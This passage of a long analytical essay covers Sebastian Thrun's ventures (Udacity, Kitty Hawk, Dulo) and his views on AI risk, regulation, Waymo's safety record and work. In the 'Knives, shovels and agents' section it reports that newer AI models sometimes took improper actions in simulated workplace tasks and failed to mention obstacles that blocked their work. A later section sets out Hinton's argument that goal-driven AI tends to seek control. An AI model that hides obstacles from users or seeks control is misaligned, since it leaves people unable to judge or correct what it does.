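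The remark was unusually frank for a founder talking about his own company. It was also convenient, because Udacity announced paid courses that week. The first, on handling large datasets, came from the software company Cloudera and cost $105 a month. The videos stayed free, and the fee covered a coach and a certificate. By 2014 Thrun was promising Lashinsky that a stuck student would get help from a person within 30 seconds.

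The prices reflect a cost that the original idea overlooked. Recorded lectures and automatic grading cost cents per student, but most people who aren't already good at studying alone also need someone to notice when they're stuck. The cost of that help per student stays about the same no matter how many enroll.

In June 2014 Udacity and AT&T launched the nanodegree, a paid certificate in a single job skill such as Android programming. At $200 a month, a student who took six to nine months would pay $1,200 to $1,800, according to The Next Web (2015). A more expensive version promised a refund to students who didn't find work. Investors valued Udacity at $1 billion in 2015. Thrun stepped down as chief executive in April 2016, according to EdSurge's *What Sebastian Thrun Has Learned at Udacity* (2016), and stayed on as chairman. That September he said he would send his own son to a traditional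 university (Kokalitcheva, *Udacity Chief Says He Would Send His Son to a Traditional University*, 2016). This hardly contradicted Udacity's business, which by then was job training for adults.

Udacity's business never justified its valuation. The company was still unprofitable in early 2018, and in 2019 it laid off about a fifth of its staff. In 2017 Udacity spun off Voyage, a self-driving taxi company that tested cars in retirement communities until Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, bought it in 2021.

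### The Georgia Tech degree

The most successful product of the original idea is the Georgia Institute of Technology's online master's degree in computer science, which opened in January 2014 with Udacity and AT&T as partners. It cost about $7,000 in total, a small fraction of what many American universities charge for a master's. Thrun writes on his Stanford page that the program has more than 10,000 graduates and that he founded it with Zvi Galil, then Georgia Tech's dean of computing.

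Calling him a co-founder is fair, because Udacity provided the platform and helped produce the courses. But Georgia Tech supplied the professors, handled admissions and put its name on the diploma, which made people willing to spend years on the degree. The students also already had bachelor's degrees, so they resembled the summer group at San José much more than the spring one.

Cheap online courses can give a serious education to very large numbers of people who already know how to study. Udacity didn't find an inexpensive way to teach people who don't, and after 2013 it mostly stopped trying.

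### The sale, and the GDP of Egypt

In March 2024 the consulting firm Accenture announced that it was buying Udacity for LearnVantage, its new training business. Accenture did not disclose the price, but said it planned to invest $1 billion in LearnVantage over three years. Udacity reported 16.9 million enrolled learners that year. Thrun's page gives the number as "over 35 million students", and he doesn't explain the difference. Both figures mostly count people who signed up, and the 2011 course showed that sign-ups mean little.

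In April 2026 Thrun made a bolder claim to Bessemer Venture Partners: "We materially lifted the GDP of Egypt." He gave no figures. Udacity's *Seven years of student success* does list Egypt among the six countries where the company had operations. The Next Web reported that in 2015 Google paid for 2,000 Egyptians to take the Android nanodegree and helped translate courses into Arabic. The Egyptian government later sponsored a program with Udacity that had a target of 100,000 people.

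The courses may well have changed thousands of Egyptian careers, but they are very unlikely to have "materially" raised the country's GDP. Egypt has about 110 million inhabitants, so 100,000 trainees are less than 0.1% of the population. If every trainee finished and then added as much to the economy as an average Egyptian produces in a year, GDP would rise by less than 0.1%, too little to see in the national statistics. A rise of 1% would take more than a million such people. Software developers who work for foreign clients can add several times the average, but many trainees don't finish and others would have learned to program anyway.

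### Who founded Kitty Hawk?

Thrun's other large venture of the decade was in aviation. He told Heuer (2021), in *Sebastian Thrun and his positive faith in technology*, that after years of work on cars he realized that a better way to make transport safe was to move it into the air, where there is plenty of room.

Zee.Aero started in 2010 to develop an electric aircraft that takes off vertically (an eVTOL, or flying car). Larry Page paid for it himself, and press reports in 2016 put his spending at over $100 million. Thrun writes on his web page that he founded it with Larry Page, but other accounts usually name Ilan Kroo, a Stanford professor of aeronautics who led the design. Page also financed a second company, Kitty Hawk, which began around 2015 with Thrun in charge and later absorbed Zee.Aero. Because of the merger, some histories say Kitty Hawk was founded in 2010 and list Thrun as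 the founder of the combined company.

Business Insider's *The man building flying cars for Larry Page* credits Thrun with creating Kitty Hawk, while Heuer writes that Page launched it. Both are defensible, since Thrun ran the company and Page paid for it. Thrun's claim to Zee.Aero is weaker, because in 2010 he was busy with Google's cars and Google X, and there is no sign that he ran Zee.Aero in its early years.

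### Flyer, Cora and Heaviside

Kitty Hawk worked on three aircraft, and each met a different end.

**Flyer** was a one-seat aircraft with eight battery-powered propellers, like a drone big enough to sit in. Thrun says hundreds of people learned to fly it within an hour. They didn't need a pilot's license, because Flyer was light enough to count as an ultralight under US rules. But those rules restrict ultralights to sport or recreation with one person on board, and ban them from flying over towns, so Flyer couldn't be used as transport under the exemption. Kitty Hawk built 111 Flyers and made 25,000 flights, with and without people, before it ended the project in June 2020. Thrun said the company "could not find a path to a viable business."

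**Cora**, which had started at Zee.Aero, was a two-seat air taxi meant to fly itself. Twelve small rotors lifted it, then a rear propeller pushed it forward while the wings carried it, which uses far less energy than hovering. Kitty Hawk tested Cora in New Zealand and in 2019 put it into a joint venture with Boeing, which the partners named Wisk that December.

The likely reason is certification. Before an aircraft can carry paying passengers, its maker has to prove to the aviation authorities that practically every part is safe, which takes years and hundreds of millions of dollars. Certifying an aircraft without a pilot on board was harder still, because the authorities had never approved one for passengers. Kitty Hawk had never taken any aircraft through this process, which Boeing had been doing with airliners for decades. Boeing put another $450 million into Wisk in January 2022 and took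 full ownership in 2023.

**Heaviside**, which Kitty Hawk presented in 2019, had one seat and was designed to be much quieter than a helicopter so that it could land near homes. It cost $300,000 to make, according to Heuer. Kitty Hawk hoped that a mass-produced two-seat version, shared among many riders, would cost no more per mile than a car.

Heaviside had only one seat, so it could work as a taxi only if it flew without a pilot on board. That meant Kitty Hawk again faced the hardest kind of certification, this time without Boeing. Its competitors Joby and Archer chose aircraft with a pilot and four passengers, partly to get approval sooner.

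In September 2022 Kitty Hawk announced that it was winding down, without giving a reason. Press reports from the year before described months of disagreement between Thrun and the engineer in charge of Heaviside, who then left. Thrun hasn't publicly tied the closure to that dispute, although he told Bessemer Venture Partners in 2026 that companies "tend to die most often from the inside". My best guess is that the reason was financial, because Heaviside was years away from any revenue and the company depended on a single investor who could stop funding it whenever he liked.

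### Cresta, Sage AI Labs and Dulo

Cresta has probably been the steadiest of Thrun's later companies. He founded it in 2017 with Zayd Enam and Tim Shi, two younger researchers from Stanford. Its software follows call-center conversations and suggests what the employee should say next. It now also automates some of the work. Others have run the company, with Thrun as an adviser.

Thrun also started smaller ventures. While at Kitty Hawk, he set up a cooking project, and a source close to him told Business Insider that he was "obsessed" with steaming food. More recently, he founded Sage AI Labs, which launched GOLD, a shopping service that uses AI agents to find products for its customers. He has published little about how many people use it.

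Thrun gave up tenure at Stanford and is now a part-time adjunct professor there. He has also founded a robotics company called Dulo, which he named in August 2026 at the end of a talk at Actuate, a robotics conference in San Francisco. He said it was "very small" and that he was not speaking about it yet. The Next Web's *Waymo pioneer Sebastian Thrun is building a stealth robotics startup* reports, citing Business Insider, that Dulo's website describes the company as developing "foundation models for hardware design" to allow "manufacturing at lightspeed", with people from Waymo, Google Brain and the Stanford AI Lab.

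Foundation models are the large, adaptable networks behind today's chatbots. One for hardware might turn a description of what a machine should do into drawings of parts a factory can make. This would fit Thrun's complaint to Bessemer Venture Partners four months earlier that robotics divides its people into hardware and software specialists who can't do each other's work. He added that he had started doing a lot of hardware himself, "even though I'm really bad at it."

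Dulo has not announced a product, customer, launch date or funding, and no news about it seems to have appeared since August.

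## What does Thrun say about the dangers and uses of AI?

Thrun has argued for a decade that people worry too much about AI. He expects it to take over dull work, give beginners the skill of experts, and save lives on the road and in medicine. He also expects people to stay in charge of it. When Swiss Life, an insurance company, asked him in 2020 or 2021 what worried him most about AI, he said that society might destroy the technology's potential through "rash regulation".

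### The 2016 article

Thrun made his case most fully in *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidt and Thrun, 2016), written with Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Alphabet. They wrote it three months after Google's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go. The article is milder than its title. They grant that doomsday scenarios are "worth thoughtful consideration", and they support research on how to interrupt AI systems and protect them from cyberattacks.

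Schmidt and Thrun base their optimism partly on history. Critics once thought the Kodak camera would destroy art, and many people thought electricity was too dangerous to use. The two write that such fears faded once millions of people had the technology and developers worked on it openly.

These examples are weaker than they look. Electricity did kill people, and it became safe because engineers and lawmakers took the danger seriously and introduced fuses, insulation and wiring codes. The article also leaves out warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos and leaded gasoline. The best version of the argument is that when millions of people use something, they find its faults and somebody fixes them. That works for faults people can survive and repair, but not for existential risk (the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control), because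 nobody could fix the fault afterward.

Schmidt and Thrun also wrote that AI "only thrives in narrow, repetitive tasks". This was a fair description of AlphaGo, which could only play Go, but it is plainly false now. Thrun gave Heuer (2026) a counterexample in *Sebastian Thrun on the next wave of AI*. When large language models first appeared, he said, nobody understood that they could write software or speak Italian, and people found out "by happenstance".

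Around the end of 2019, Thrun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that general intelligence was still "really far away" and that he didn't expect to see machine superiority in his lifetime. In April 2026 he told Bessemer Venture Partners that he hadn't foreseen the rise of language models and that it was "basically impossible for me to predict the next six months". His earlier forecast therefore deserves little weight.

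Without the claim about narrowness, the article's main argument that the danger is remote fails. Its practical advice is much sounder, because research on interrupting AI systems matters more now that the systems can do more.

### Learning from each other's mistakes

The article's most original argument draws on self-driving cars. Human drivers mostly learn from their own mistakes, so millions of people make the same ones. When one self-driving car makes an error, Schmidt and Thrun write, all the others learn from it, and new cars start with everything the old ones have learned. Thrun told Bessemer Venture Partners that this shared learning meant the cars would eventually become safer than human drivers, and that they did in about 2023.

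He added that Waymo was now "roughly 100x safer than human drivers" and could be 500 times safer a year later. He had told Heuer in a 2025 interview, published in February 2026, that Waymo "has never harmed a person".

Waymo publishes figures that can be used to test both claims. They cover every crash, regardless of fault, and compare Waymo's cars with average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows the latest figures and those from six months earlier, with crash counts calculated from the published percentages.

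| Data through | Driverless miles | Serious-injury crashes: Waymo | Serious-injury crashes: human drivers | All injury crashes: Waymo | All injury crashes: human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 3 | 38 | about 120 | about 670 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 3 | 58 | about 180 | about 1,020 |

By June, Waymo had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers (92% in December) and 82% fewer injury crashes of any kind. That makes the cars about 19 times safer by the first measure and between five and six times safer by the second. Because there were only three serious crashes, the first ratio is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 94, just below Thrun's figure of 100.

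Nobody could confirm 500 within a year, because at that rate the cars would have one serious crash every 2.3 billion miles, more than eight times the distance they had driven by June.

The claim "never harmed a person" is harder to defend, because people were hurt in about 180 crashes, including seven that injured pedestrians and nine that injured cyclists. Thrun may have meant that the software has never been to blame, though he didn't say so. Nearly half of these crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and in many of them a human driver probably ran into the back of a Waymo, but Waymo's figures don't show who was at fault.

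The real record is impressive enough without the exaggeration. The number of serious crashes did not rise during the last 100 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 20. (It could still go up, because Waymo waits for the police report before it counts a crash as serious.)

The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The institute's researchers took the crash reports for about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial scrapes, and kept the crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, which almost exactly matches the company's own figure. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin,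 where the sample was small. The mileage still came from Waymo, which provides it voluntarily, while its competitors don't publish theirs.

The comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where Waymo had safety problems in 2026. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported in June that several cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways because they kept entering work zones. The DMV called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it, including Miami and San Francisco (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving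 cars*).

So before all the cars can learn from an error, engineers have to find its cause, change the software and test the change. In this case, they still hadn't solved the problem five months after the recall.

Cars that share software also share its flaws. If 4,000 human drivers each have a one in 1,000 chance of misreading a closed ramp, about four of them will get it wrong. If 4,000 cars run the same program and it can't handle that kind of ramp, all of them will get it wrong. Thrun could answer that a company can also pull every car off the freeway within days, which nobody can do with bad human drivers, and for cars this is a good answer.

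### Knives, shovels and agents

Thrun often compares AI to simple tools. In *Technology, AI and ethics*, an interview from about 2020, he told Görlach that a kitchen knife can cut vegetables or hurt someone, and that "the person decides whether to act ethically." He also used the knife example on PBS, and he told both Fridman and Swiss Life that AI is like a shovel.

The comparison works well for a program that diagnoses a condition from a photograph, since a doctor then decides what to do, but not for agents, which are AI systems that get a goal and choose the steps themselves. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. That is progress, but models still sometimes do things they shouldn't during ordinary work. In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention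 obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, and users can't make ethical decisions about events they don't know about.

Thrun's own cars are an even simpler counterexample. Potter mentions a video in which a Waymo tries to pass a police traffic break, where officers slow down all the traffic behind them. Any passenger in that car would have had no say in what it did. Thrun also told Heuer that in the future "your AI will interview my AI", which describes a conversation in which neither person chooses the words.

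Thrun can reply that somebody still built the agent and switched it on. On Fridman's podcast he said that the ethics of using the shovel are always with people, and that "it has to be this way". This makes sense as a rule about who should take the blame, because it stops companies from blaming their software. But it leaves open how likely the software is to do something that nobody wanted. In 2016 Thrun supported research on how to interrupt AI, which is research that a shovel doesn't require.

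### Regulation and liability

Thrun told Heuer that he isn't against regulation, but that it should come "when it's clear what the abuse is". Until then, he would rely on liability. Companies like Waymo have to pay if they kill someone, so it is up to them to find out whether their product is safe enough.

He worries most about Europe, which in his view has more and better-educated people than the United States but spends its time debating risks and rules. He wants it to start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He cites drones in Ukraine, where there is hardly any regulation and "massive innovation", as evidence that loose rules help. Ukraine does show how fast engineers can work without rules, but it is at war and much of the innovation goes into killing people more efficiently, so it is an odd model for a technology that is supposed to be safe.

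His better examples, however, support regulating a technology before its abuse is clear. On Fridman's podcast, he praised the United States for making air travel about 100 times safer per mile than driving and for keeping nuclear energy safe. In both industries, regulators check the design before anyone may use it.

Liability wasn't the only check on self-driving cars either. California requires a permit, and the DMV's power over that permit took Waymo off the freeways. Cruise, which Thrun named along with Waymo as a company that liability keeps careful, lost its California permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path.

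Thrun gets along with regulators better than his complaints about Europe suggest. "They mean well, the same way you mean well," he told founders through Bessemer Venture Partners in April 2026, and he said that failing to win them over was a big mistake. At Kitty Hawk, he hired Michael Huerta, a former head of the Federal Aviation Administration, as an adviser. He seems to trust officials who work with engineers on a particular machine but distrust general laws that politicians write in advance.

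But if Thrun is right that nobody can see six months ahead, waiting for clear abuse is risky, because laws often take years to pass and would arrive long after the systems that made them necessary. He could reply that lawmakers can't write sensible rules for systems that nobody can foresee. Which side is right depends mostly on whether the damage can be undone. If a rule on faulty cars comes late, some people die before it passes, but it then saves many more. A late rule would be useless for a system that people could no longer control.

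Liability has a similar limit. It works well for car crashes because they are frequent, easy to count and small enough for a company to pay for. Suppose a product has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, and a company that had to pay for all of it would spend up to that much on prevention. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million a year, which gives it one-twentieth of the incentive it should have. After human extinction, no company could be held liable at all.

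To repair this, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, so that companies pay for the large risk while they can still afford to. Governments could also make developers buy insurance. Both ideas still leave the company to work out what is safe, which is what Thrun likes about liability. But they also require somebody to estimate the danger before a disaster happens, and he has shown little interest in that.

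### Work and medicine

Thrun told Heuer, "Rarely does AI directly replace people." In the same interview he predicted that machines would take over most human work within about ten years, because so much of it is repetitive. Both can be true if AI takes over tasks and people move on to others. Thrun's usual example is farming. He told Görlach that almost all Europeans once worked on the land and fewer than 2% do now, yet the rest found other work.

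The problem is how quickly AI could replace jobs. If the share of people in farming fell from 90% to 2% over 200 years, it shrank by about 2% a year. If half of all labor were automated in ten years, the share still done by people would shrink by almost 7% a year. Farming declined slowly enough for workers' children and grandchildren to learn different trades, whereas a 50-year-old accountant would have to learn a new one himself. Thrun's experience at Udacity showed how hard it is to retrain people who aren't already good at studying.

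Some of his other predictions also look a lot like replacement. He thinks that with AI's help, a manager could lead 30 or 40 people instead of the usual seven. A company with 1,000 ordinary employees needs about 167 managers, counting managers of managers, if each leads seven people, but only about 30 if each leads 35. People who create content will be "at least five times as efficient", he says, so they will keep their jobs only if people want about five times as much content. That may well happen with software, for which he thinks demand is "infinite", but it seems unlikely for most things.

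The 2016 article offered Lee Sedol as a model for everyone, because he had become a better player by studying AlphaGo. Professional Go players did improve in the years after the match. Lee retired in 2019 because, he said, even the best human player now faced an opponent nobody could beat.

Thrun talks most enthusiastically about using AI in medicine. He and his Stanford students trained a network on about 129,000 photographs of skin conditions, and it recognized skin cancer about as accurately as certified dermatologists. He told Fridman about a friend whose doctor, a collaborator on the study, thought a mole was probably harmless but tried the program on his phone anyway. The program classified the mole as melanoma, and a biopsy confirmed it.

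Thrun then imagines AI that checks everyone regularly, perhaps in the shower, and catches cancers before they cause symptoms. This is much harder than judging a suspicious mole, because almost everyone it checks will be healthy. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 people tested have a certain cancer, and the test detects nine of them but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. It will flag about 509 people, about 500 of whom don't have the cancer.

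Robotics, Thrun's own field, offers a possible remedy. When a robot's position is uncertain, it takes another reading, and a phone could similarly photograph the same mole every month. This helps only if the errors vary between readings, so it wouldn't help if the program misjudged a harmless mole in the same way each time.

### Thrun and Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has come to nearly the opposite view. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that month he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In December 2024 he roughly estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 30 years.

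One of Hinton's main reasons also makes Thrun optimistic. Thousands of copies of a network can each learn something different and then share all of it, while people can only pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing. Thrun concludes that self-driving cars will soon drive better than people do, while Hinton concludes that such systems will come to know far more than any person, and that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. They agree about how machines learn but disagree about what a very capable system would do with its abilities.

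Hinton argues that a system with a goal will tend to seek more control, because control helps with almost any goal. The system needn't hate anyone or resemble a film villain to do this. Thrun came closest to answering this argument when Swiss Life suggested to him that the tools might one day take control. He said that people already live with machines that outdo them, such as cars that go faster than anyone can run, and that he saw no reason why people wouldn't stay in charge, except in "crazy Hollywood science fiction". But a car has no goals of its own, so his answer doesn't address Hinton's concern.

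A stronger reply would be that people can still switch today's systems off and that Hinton's percentages are guesses. Thrun doesn't make that reply in either of his 2026 interviews, and he doesn't discuss extinction or loss of control in them. The closest he comes is when he talks about agents with Heuer and says that company bosses hear "a lot of over-hyped claims" about AI and too little about how to make it practical.
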